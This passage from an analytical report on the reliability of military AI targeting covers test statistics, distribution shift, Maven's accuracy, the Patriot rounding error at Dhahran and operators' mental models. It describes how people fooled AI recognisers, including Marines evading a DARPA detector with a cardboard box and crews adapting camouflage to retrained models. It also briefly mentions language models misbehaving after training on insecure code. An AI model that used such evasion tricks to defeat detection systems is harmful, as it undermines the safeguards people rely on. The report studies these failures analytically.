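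Armed forces can expect more help from this research after an accident than before one. An investigator who has the input and the exact version of the model can look for the features that were active then. That could help them learn more from near-misses, but only once a failure has happened and somebody has noticed it.

### How many trials it takes

If people must find failures by trial, they need to know how many trials to run. By the earlier formula for accidents, a system that fails with probability p on each independent trial has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n trials in a row, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 percent, so np must be at least about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore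 about 3/n.

The table's last column gives the time needed at the 2026 Iran campaign's average pace of about 340 strikes a day, if every strike counted as a trial and somebody checked every result.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 340 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 years |
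| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 24 years |

If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 470,000 trials instead of 300,000 to rule out the same rate of 1 in 100,000.

Retraining restarts the count of trials, because it can change any of the parameters. Changing only the random seed was enough to make the 50 copies of ResNet-50 disagree on 16 percent of images. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, no version gets more than about 30,000 trials, even at wartime pace. Operational experience could never show that such a system fails less often than about once in 10,000 uses, however reliable it was.

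Testers can run a model on stored images at great speed, without waiting for a war, and rerun the same images on each new version, so the number of tests needed is not the main difficulty. People have to label the images with the right answers, but at ten seconds an image, 300,000 labels take about 830 hours, which ten people could finish in a little over two weeks. A few hundred images are enough to reveal the problem in a recogniser that gets 40 percent of its identifications wrong, as Maven's did in its 2024 test.

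Independent trials are harder to get. At 30 frames a second, 300,000 frames amount to less than three hours of drone video, which might show only a few dozen vehicles. A model that classifies one frame of a lorry correctly will probably classify the next one correctly too, so the number of independent trials is much closer to the number of vehicles than to the number of frames. The bound also assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images in use, and a new enemy or season can change that mix. If engineers keep choosing the version that scores best on one stored set, that set gradually stops being a fair test. Stored images are also not enough to test for rare and serious failures of the whole chain, such as an unintended engagement that neither the software nor its operators stop, because those trials have to include the operators.

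In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli showed that conventional software has a version of this problem. They considered a flight-control computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a computer would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before its first failure. Testing one computer for that long would take 1.14 million years, and spreading the hours across 10,000 computers would take 114 years. A statistically sound result would take even longer, because one failure is a very small sample.

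They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement so far instead of starting again after each repair. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would have taken around 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a learned system, because retraining that fixes one error can cause another.

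Few weapons need to be as reliable as a flight-control computer, and engineers can demonstrate lower levels of reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their 1.14 million years of testing fall to 16 months, as long as checking the answers takes no extra time. This exception might cover a planning tool that a staff uses a few times a day, but it would not cover a drone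 that processes video continuously.

### Wind tunnels and test firings

Designers have always tested aircraft in wind tunnels and guns on firing ranges because they could not work everything out on paper. An engineer might therefore ask why testing would not also be enough for a learned recogniser.

The trials were fairly similar, but the designers could use physical theory to work out what each result implied for conditions they had not tried. Air flows around a scale model in the same pattern as around the full-size aircraft if both have the same Reynolds number (density times speed times length, divided by viscosity) and the same Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). A wind tunnel test at matching values is therefore evidence about an aircraft that nobody has built yet. Engineers also load an airliner's wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service.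 They do not have to test every smaller load of the same kind, since mechanics implies that the wing will bear those too. A gunner who knows how far a shell travels at elevations of 20 and 30 degrees can calculate its range at 25.

No known law lets us infer how a recogniser will label one image from how it labelled similar ones. Two photographs that look nearly the same to a person can get different labels, and a recogniser that finds tanks in thick fog may miss them in thin fog. Researchers who fit epidemic models face a similar problem, because many forecasts match the early cases, but they can use outside knowledge to choose among them. Doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, which fixes the parameter D and so selects one forecast. This works because D stands for something measurable in the world, whereas a single parameter in an image recogniser does not.

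Butler and Finelli make a similar distinction for ordinary software. They write that hardware wears out according to the laws of physics, while programming errors come from faulty human reasoning, and there is little hope of deriving the frequency of those errors from fundamental laws. Ordinary software therefore lacks such a theory too, as machine learning does, although an engineer can at least read a program's code.

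Machine learning has some regularities of its own. D'Amour and colleagues cite research showing that larger models trained on more data also do better on many robustness tests, roughly in step with their ordinary scores. A supplier can use this trend to forecast the average performance of its next model. But the trend holds across models of different sizes, and it was almost no help in telling the 50 copies of ResNet-50 apart. It also can't be used to predict which images a model will get wrong.

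Without a theory that predicts performance in one condition from performance in another, testers have to sample the conditions themselves. Browne and Bailey observe that a physical system might need only a few test conditions, while an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties. They think the standard Pentagon scale for judging new technology doesn't account for this difference. The scale runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operations, and a model can reach 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment. One such demonstration is weaker evidence for a recogniser than for a wing, because testing a wing at the edge of its limits reveals a great deal about how it will behave within them, while a recogniser's result shows only how it performed in that test.

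## Brittleness when conditions differ from training

Project Maven's engineers trained their first models mostly on drone video from the Middle East. When the military used the models in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, as Katrina Manson told The Wire China. This is an example of brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those in training. A model's failure rate in one place can therefore be much higher than the rate testers measured in another.

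### Four forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the conditions it meets in use. In image recognition, the engineers' examples follow a probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each kind of image x occurs with each right answer y, such as "tank" or "lorry". In use, the images and answers follow a distribution Q(x, y), and a shift has occurred if Q differs from P. Testers measure the average error under P, which may differ from the average error users get under Q.

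| Form | What changes | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs (covariate shift) | Q(x) differs from P(x), but the right answer for each image stays the same | Tanks in snow, for a model trained on desert video |
| Changed base rates (label shift) | Q(y) differs from P(y), but each kind of vehicle looks the same as before | A few tanks among many lorries, after training on equal numbers |
| Changed meaning (concept shift) | The right answer for the same image differs | A type of tank that only the enemy used now also belongs to an ally |
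| Inputs chosen by an enemy | Q depends on the model itself | A crew covers its tank with whatever makes the model miss it |

A single object can involve more than one of these. For example, a tank that has lost its turret looks unlike the tanks in the training pictures and is no longer worth firing a missile at.

War tends to cause all four. Armed forces collect most of their images where their drones already fly, usually the site of the previous war. Maven began with the Middle East because its data came from there. In a new war, fighting destroys some vehicles, scatters others among civilian traffic and leaves captured ones in use by the other side. The people the drones watch also have a strong reason to make the model fail.

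More pictures can fix a problem with snow, but an enemy adapts to the retrained model. If the new version recognises tanks under netting, their crews will try something else, and the model will again face conditions that differ from its training. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* makes this point about recognition models on drones, which need continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy refines its evasion. Evasion does not always succeed, though, and the same analysis credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye.

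### When tanks become rare

A change in base rates can make a detector's alerts unreliable even if the detector works exactly as before. Suppose it flags 95 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 2 percent of other vehicles. If π is the fraction of vehicles that are tanks, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are right:

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)).

| Tanks among 10,000 vehicles | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alerts that are right |
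|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | about 10 | 200 | 5% |

The detector's overall accuracy rises from 96.5 percent in the first row to 98 percent in the third, because it classifies ordinary vehicles slightly more accurately than tanks and nearly all the vehicles are now ordinary. A commander who received only the overall figure would see a small improvement even though two alerts in three were wrong. To make 98 percent of alerts correct again with so few tanks present, engineers would have to cut the false flags from 1 ordinary vehicle in 50 to about 1 in 5,000.

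An army can cause this shift by destroying its targets. If an area holds 500 tanks and 500 lorries, and the army destroys 495 of the tanks, only 1 percent of the remaining vehicles are tanks. The share of alerts that are correct then falls from 98 to 32 percent, even if the detector ignores all the wrecks.

Base-rate shift is also the easiest form to correct, because staff can estimate the new rate from the alerts. If a fraction a of all vehicles sets off an alert, then

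π = (a − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02).

If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks and 2.93 percent of all the vehicles set off an alert, the formula correctly estimates the share of tanks at 1 percent. But it works only if the share of tanks is all that has changed. If snow has also raised the share of other vehicles falsely flagged from 2 to 3 percent, the formula gives about 2 percent, twice the true share of tanks.

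Commanders can also raise the base rate by choosing where to use a system. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument Manson has heard that, in a Pacific war, American forces could give civilian ships time to leave a section of sea, then treat everything left there as hostile and accept a less accurate algorithm. If 80 percent of the remaining vessels were hostile, more than 99 percent of alerts from a detector with the error rates above would be correct. But a fishing boat that had missed the warning to leave would still have a 2 percent chance of being flagged, the same as anywhere else.

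### Maven outside the desert

Maven's 2024 score of 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, came from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven's success rate fell elsewhere. The 60 percent figure does not separate missed objects from false alarms, so it cannot be used in the formula above to calculate how many alerts were right. It also does not show how performance varied by terrain.

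According to Manson's interviews, detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 percent in 2022. The algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

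The Americans then collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and got suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the models, in some cases overnight. The scores began to recover, though Manson says this took time. Manson also reports that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The percentages are therefore approximate, but poor measurement is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

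Perrow would probably not call this a system accident, because snow in Ukraine in February was foreseeable and the problem was in one component. But fixing it required pictures that nobody could take until the invasion had begun. If the models had needed even one night of retraining in the Iran campaign, the retrained versions would have arrived after the busiest day of the war.

The Pentagon has tried to prepare earlier for a war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) cites Manson on one cause, ocean spray on a drone boat's lens, which could make the algorithm lose track of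 a ship. Bateman and Manson say that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on American drones. They attribute this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many makes of drone, neither of which is brittleness.

Maven may well be more accurate now than in 2024. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since then, but it describes the whole targeting platform and gives no figure for recognition. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to show whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has narrowed.

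### A missile detector and a cardboard box

A much smaller change caused a similar collapse in a US Air Force test. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official. An experimental target recognition program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from one angle, but did badly when the angle changed. According to Air Force Times, the program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent. These are a general's round numbers for one experiment, but they show that a program can be highly confident when it is mostly wrong, so a user may get no warning that its accuracy has dropped.

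DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether people could fool a system meant to detect them. Engineers spent six days improving the system with help from a team of Marines, according to Business Insider. Eight Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the system missed all eight. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* takes the story from Scharre's later book, *Four Battlegrounds*.

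The Marines only had to guess what the training data had left out, without knowing anything about the system's parameters. The data presumably included many examples of people walking but none of people somersaulting. This was an informal game with one early prototype, so it doesn't show how often such tricks would work today. Engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training set the next day, and the Marines would have had to think of something else. The tricks also limit the troops who use them, since troops who somersault for 300 metres are slow and cannot do much else.

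### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its exact target there by itself. The target was most likely the station's propane tanks, which the drone had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station.

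The evidence that no pilot was flying the drone is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the investigation's main findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and Ukrainian experts who read the code said it showed which kinds of target the drone would attack. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in their photographs were its own, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

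It is much less clear that the crash was a case of brittleness, which would mean that the drone worked well in the conditions it was trained in and failed because Zaporizhzhia was different. The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. This is some evidence of brittleness, since a simulated street can easily lack a wall that stands in the real one.

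But hitting a wall on the way to a target looks more like a failure of steering than of recognition. A drone that turns too wide could hit the same wall even if it had trained on a perfect copy of the street. Other drones from the Russian tests failed to detonate, so the hardware was unreliable too. Inaccuracy is the simpler explanation until an investigator can compare how often these drones missed in the simulator with how often they missed over the city.

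Neither explanation accounts for all of the harm. Local air-defence officials say Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have struck gas containers at a petrol station in a city and might have killed more people.

### Larger models and human observers

Good evidence shows that larger models with broader training lose less accuracy when conditions change. Broader training covers more kinds of scene, so fewer of the scenes a model encounters in use are new. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on objects in unusual settings, while a larger model trained on far more images lost about 40 percent.

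A loss of 40 percent is still large, and broad training may help less with military targets than with weather. Public image collections contain many pictures of snow but presumably few aerial pictures of camouflaged rocket launchers. Browne and Bailey (2025) quote a finding that current models are "often brittle when operating at the edges of their performance competence" and that it is hard to anticipate where those edges lie. The second problem is more serious for a commander, who could keep a system away from those edges if they were known.

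People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, and often in familiar ones. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. In August 2021 an American strike there killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators took ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. Manson describes how, before Maven, teams of five watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Even the analysts who outperformed Maven in 2024 were wrong about one time in six.

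A fair comparison would test analysts and models on the same unfamiliar pictures. The 2024 result is often used as an argument against Maven, but it compared them on one set of tests and doesn't show how much worse analysts used to the desert would have done in a Ukrainian winter. Their performance would probably have dropped less than the models' did. Someone who has never seen a tank without its turret can usually work out what has happened to it, and can also say when a picture is too poor to judge. People under pressure don't always do so, as the Afghan strike showed.

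### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A brittle system would be much safer if it gave a warning whenever conditions had moved outside its training. The confidence score seems made for this, but it usually measures something else. Many recognisers give each label i a score sᵢ and turn the scores into confidences with a formula called softmax:

confidence in label i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose that the only labels are tank, lorry and car, and that a picture of a combine harvester gets scores of 4, 1 and 0. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "tank" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 94 percent. The confidences must add up to 100 percent, and none of it can go to "something else". The 94 percent means only that "tank" fits much better than "lorry" or "car". This is one way in which a program could be right 25 percent of the time at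 90 percent confidence. Engineers can add a label for other objects, but the model will learn it only from the other objects they thought to include.

Language models have a related weakness. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When the questions concerned things that do not exist, the models made up answers as much as 94 percent of the time. Training data cannot supply a right answer to such a question, so the only good response is "I don't know." The wide range suggests that some models do this far better than others. That difference would matter to an intelligence officer who asks about an enemy unit that was never formed.

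Another method is to run several separately trained models on the same picture and treat disagreement as a warning. This takes more computing power and can produce many false warnings. For example, an alarm based on two of the ResNet-50 copies would go off for about one familiar picture in six. Engineers could use more copies and sound the alarm only when several disagree, but then they would miss some unfamiliar pictures. Models trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer.

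Some warnings don't require the model. A drone's computer already records its position, height, camera angle and the date, so engineers could write an ordinary rule that alerts the operator when any of these is outside the range in the training data. Such a rule would have given a warning in the Philippines and in the Ukrainian winter, and probably when the Air Force changed its sensor angle. It would not help when one side captures a tank and uses it against the other, because nothing in the picture or the flight data need change. It would also have missed the Marines, who approached the same robot they had just spent six days helping to train.

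## Whether these failures differ in kind from ordinary software bugs

Ordinary software also fails when armed forces use it in conditions its makers did not expect. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, missed an Iraqi Scud missile because of a rounding error. Engineers found the error, explained it exactly and corrected it, so the case is a good standard for judging a learned system's errors.

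### The missed Scud at Dhahran

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), when the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missible would be next and processed radar echoes only from that area, called the range gate. The system treated an object inside the gate as a real Scud, and the battery did not fire if the gate was empty.

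The prediction depended on time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that the stored value was

0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046.

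Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours, the clock would tick 3.6 million times and lose about a third of a second. GAO calculated how far this error moved the range gate.

| Hours switched on | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

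After about 20 hours the gate had shifted by 50 percent, and the system could no longer track a Scud. (GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour it gives elsewhere, the last shift would be about 575 metres, still far too large for tracking.) On 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to engage a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

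The army had already corrected the Patriot's software when the battery at Dhahran failed on 25 February 1991. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the radar's range gate after eight hours of continuous use, and it released new software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a failure. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

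Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone could not explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the battery was switched on. If both pulse times, t₁ and t₂, have the same relative error ε = 2⁻²⁰, the computed gap between them is

t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε).

For pulses one second apart, the error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. But while adapting the Patriot to fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not put it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an old-style time from a new-style one:

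t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁.

The last term grows for as long as the battery stays on and reaches 0.34 seconds at 100 hours. The rounding error had been harmless until an incomplete improvement made it fatal.

### The dispute and four tests

ARI, an American AI policy group, argues in an April 2026 paper that learned systems fail in a new way. Engineers could trace an Aegis or Patriot accident back through the system's written IF-THEN rules, but nobody writes a trained model's decision rules. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly says that the British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown could list its causes, but that there will be limits to how far anyone can explain an AI error.

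Ding objects in *Machine Failing* that such analyses gloss over the fact that armed forces will field military AI as software, so it will have software's usual problems with requirements, contractors and users. UNIDIR's list of causes of failure in autonomous weapons fits this view. It includes coding errors, poor interfaces, jamming and too little testing, all of which also affect weapons that run on written rules.

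Both sides are partly right, and it helps to ask four narrower questions about any fault:

1. Can engineers locate it?
2. Did it violate a specification?
3. Can they repair it without changing behaviour elsewhere?
4. Does the repair guarantee that it will not recur?

### Locating the fault

GAO's staff checked the army's explanation of the Dhahran failure by reading the program, down to the machine instructions that lost accuracy. Nobody can trace a neural network's mislabelling of a lorry as a tank in the same way. Every multiplication inside the network may be correct, and no single parameter is wrong. Even if an interpretability tool finds a feature that contributed to the error, that feature may help the network label many other pictures correctly.

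Large hand-written programs can be nearly as hard to understand as neural networks. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, puts the source code of the Patriot's control computer at over a million lines. Nobody can keep that much in mind, which may be why programmers missed some of the places that needed the new time conversion. But they could have searched the code for every use of the clock, and a network's parameters contain nothing similar to search for.

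Some faults in written software are also harder to reproduce than a network's mistakes. When a program does several things at once, the result can depend on which finishes first, and this may vary from run to run. Adding a line of code to record what happens can change the timing enough to hide the fault. If such a fault appears in one run in 10,000, the program has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 test runs in a row.

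Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026), in *AIFaultBench*, tried to reproduce 770 reported bugs in AI software. They allowed three hours for each, fixed the random seeds, and counted a bug as reproduced only if the same failure occurred three times in a row. They reproduced 652. Another 46 needed hardware, data or other resources they didn't have, and the remaining 72 did not recur, or varied with chance or the software version. They had chosen well-documented reports, so engineers who start from a vague complaint probably reproduce a smaller share.

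A recogniser with fixed parameters is deterministic, although ARI says that machine-learning systems are not, so engineers can usually reproduce its mistakes from stored images. The 1991 Patriot was deterministic too, yet it could track a Scud or lose it depending on how long ago the crew had switched it on. Nobody could see this without records, and American commanders had refused to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The army learned of the problem from Israeli crews who used them. By the first test, therefore, the two kinds of failure differ greatly, but in degree. Engineers can explain written code much more fully than a machine-learning system, but they sometimes fail to find the fault, and good records help with both.

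### Whether there was a specification

The Patriot may not have violated its specification at Dhahran. Its designers had planned for it to run for a few hours at one site, but the battery ran for over 100 hours. Accidents in which software meets its requirements are common enough that Ding builds part of his theory on them. In its report on the *McCain* collision, for example, the navy blamed the crew and found that the software had worked flawlessly. The second test, as worded, therefore doesn't separate learned systems from ordinary ones.

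The two kinds of failure differ in whether engineers can write the missing requirement afterwards. For the Patriot, they can require the computed time between two pulses to be correct to within one part in a million, however long the system has been on. That covers every future case, and a programmer can check the code against it. Nobody can write such a requirement for a tank recogniser, so a contract has to set a minimum score instead, such as finding 90 percent of the tanks in a test. A recogniser that misses one tank in ten meets that requirement, so no single miss violates it.

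This applies to recognition and similar tasks, but less to networks with a few well-understood inputs, such as the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues verified.

### Repairing it

Retraining can cure one error and cause another because the same parameters help to produce every label. A recogniser with only two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose it measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly a picture suggests tank tracks and a gun barrel, and computes

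score = w₁ × tracks + w₂ × barrel.

The classifier labels a vehicle a tank if the vehicle's score is above 1. Both weights start at 1, and a lorry carrying a long pipe scores 1.2, so the classifier wrongly labels it a tank. Training corrects this by lowering the weights to 0.88 and 0.76, with each reduction proportional to the lorry's corresponding measurement.

| Vehicle | Tracks | Barrel | Original score | After correcting the lorry | After retraining on the first two |
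|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry with a pipe | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.20, wrong | 0.96, right | 0.96, right |
| Tank behind a wall | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10, right | 0.90, wrong | 1.04, right |
| Tank in long grass | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.10, right | 0.86, wrong | 0.68, wrong |

After the correction, the system classifies the lorry correctly but no longer detects either tank. If engineers notice the tank behind the wall and retrain on the first two pictures together, they can get both right with weights of 1.6 and 0.4, but the tank in the grass then scores even lower. No pair of weights gets all three pictures right.

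A real recogniser has millions of parameters and can usually fit all three pictures if engineers include them all in training. Engineers can also test each new version on a large stored set of pictures and reject it if it does worse. Neither step prevents new errors on pictures that nobody has stored. Training on one task can also change behaviour on unrelated ones, as when training language models on insecure code made them misbehave on other subjects.

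Programmers cannot always make a clean local repair to ordinary software. In the Patriot, an earlier improvement had caused the fault. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, in which failures often involved several components even when the fix was in a single file. But the Patriot's programmers could have found the side effect by reading about half a dozen places in the code, whereas engineers cannot read a neural network to find which images a change will affect. The third test therefore marks a real difference, although repairs to written software are often not clean or local either.

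The two failures differ most on the fourth test. Once every part of the Patriot's program converts time in the same way, the first equation above holds for every clock reading, and the fault cannot return unless somebody changes the code. Retraining on the lorry guarantees at most that one version of the model labels that one picture correctly. The model may still mistake the same lorry for a tank from another angle, and the next retraining may undo the correction. Engineers cannot guarantee more because they lack the exact requirement discussed under the second test.

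Even in written software, engineers can guarantee a fix only for a fault they understand, which excludes a timing fault that nobody can find. Correcting the Patriot's clock also did not stop the system from classifying a Tornado jet as a missile 12 years later.

Engineers in a hurry often put off repairing the code. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2 percent of them by rolling back to an earlier version or setting, and only 7.6 percent by changing code. A military force can roll back a learned model just as easily, but the earlier version's errors return with it.

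### How often the model is at fault

These differences concern only the learned part of a system, and many failures start elsewhere. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three programs that use language models to write software. They traced 10.0 percent of the bugs to the behaviour of the AI, 21.4 percent to connections with other software, and 15.9 percent to configuration and setup. At Microsoft, the main causes were infrastructure (27.2 percent), configuration (24.5 percent) and bugs in code (21.5 percent).

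AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other programs, fail in similarly ordinary ways. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 projects. The most common causes were data in the wrong form for the receiving program (28.0 percent) and changes in outside software that a project relied on (21.9 percent). Some agents got the time wrong because of a bad date conversion, an error similar to the Dhahran fault. In self-driving software, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and He, 2025) found that path planning, data flow and configuration were prominent among 1,331 bug fixes.

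An ordinary hardware or software fault can look like a flaw in the model. At Microsoft, faulty graphics chips could make a sound model produce gibberish, and retraining the model would not have helped. A drone whose video feed showed red as blue might mistake lorries for tanks, and a programmer could permanently fix the error with one line of code.

Recent accidents with military drones also involved software faults, though public accounts don't make clear what type of software failed. In a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. The YFQ-42, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed in April 2026 because of a glitch in its new autopilot, according to the manufacturer's president in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42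 Mishap*. Engineers can build an autopilot from written rules, learned parameters or both, so the word "glitch" does not show which kind of fault it was.

None of these studies shows that model errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues generally count a model's inaccuracy as a bug only if it is consistent, and they note that users seldom report such errors. The Microsoft study had no category for a fault in the model itself, although 14.5 percent of the serious incidents appeared as invalid output. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in other services, partly because monitors that watch for crashes and delays can miss a wrong answer.

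The share of failures attributed to the model depends heavily on whether one counts defects or wrong results. At Maven's 2024 accuracy of 60 percent, engineers who logged every misidentification as a bug would have logged about 400 per thousand identifications, and the model would probably have caused most of them. Engineers can use a list of defects to decide where to look when something breaks, but the number of wrong results is a better guide to the danger.

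After an accident, investigators can often tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the system around it by running the stored input through the same version of the model on equipment they know works. If the error disappears, the original hardware or the surrounding software probably caused it. If the error remains, they should check whether the input was damaged before it reached the model before blaming the model.

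## What operators can know about an opaque system

An analyst who sees a yellow box on Maven's screen has to accept or reject the label long before any investigator could rerun the image. To decide, the analyst uses a mental model, which is a working picture of what the system does, when to rely on it and when it will fail. People form a mental model of every machine they use, even without training. The operators at Three Mile Island believed that a high pressurizer level meant the core was covered with water, which was true in normal operation but not during the accident.

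### Knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

An operator can know how a system works inside, how it normally behaves, or where it fails without knowing the other two. Most drivers can't explain how antilock brakes work. Many know that the pedal shudders when the system activates, but fewer know that the car may take longer to stop on loose gravel. That last fact matters most for safety on a gravel road, because a driver who knows it can slow down and leave more room to stop.

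*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a user's knowledge of when a model fails. The model's error boundary is a function f that is true for an input x if the model's output is correct and false otherwise. The user's mental model is a function m that is true for the inputs on which the user trusts the model. If m matched f everywhere, the user would accept every correct output and overrule every incorrect one. Wherever they differ, the user either accepts an incorrect output or rejects a correct one.

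In an experimental game, online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them and could make money only by learning when Marvin would be wrong.

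If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. When Marvin is right 80 percent of the time, a worker who accepts everything can therefore expect to earn nothing. A worker who knows that all the mistakes concern small circles can press "compute" for those, accept the rest and earn 320 cents per 100 objects. Neither worker knows anything about how Marvin works inside.

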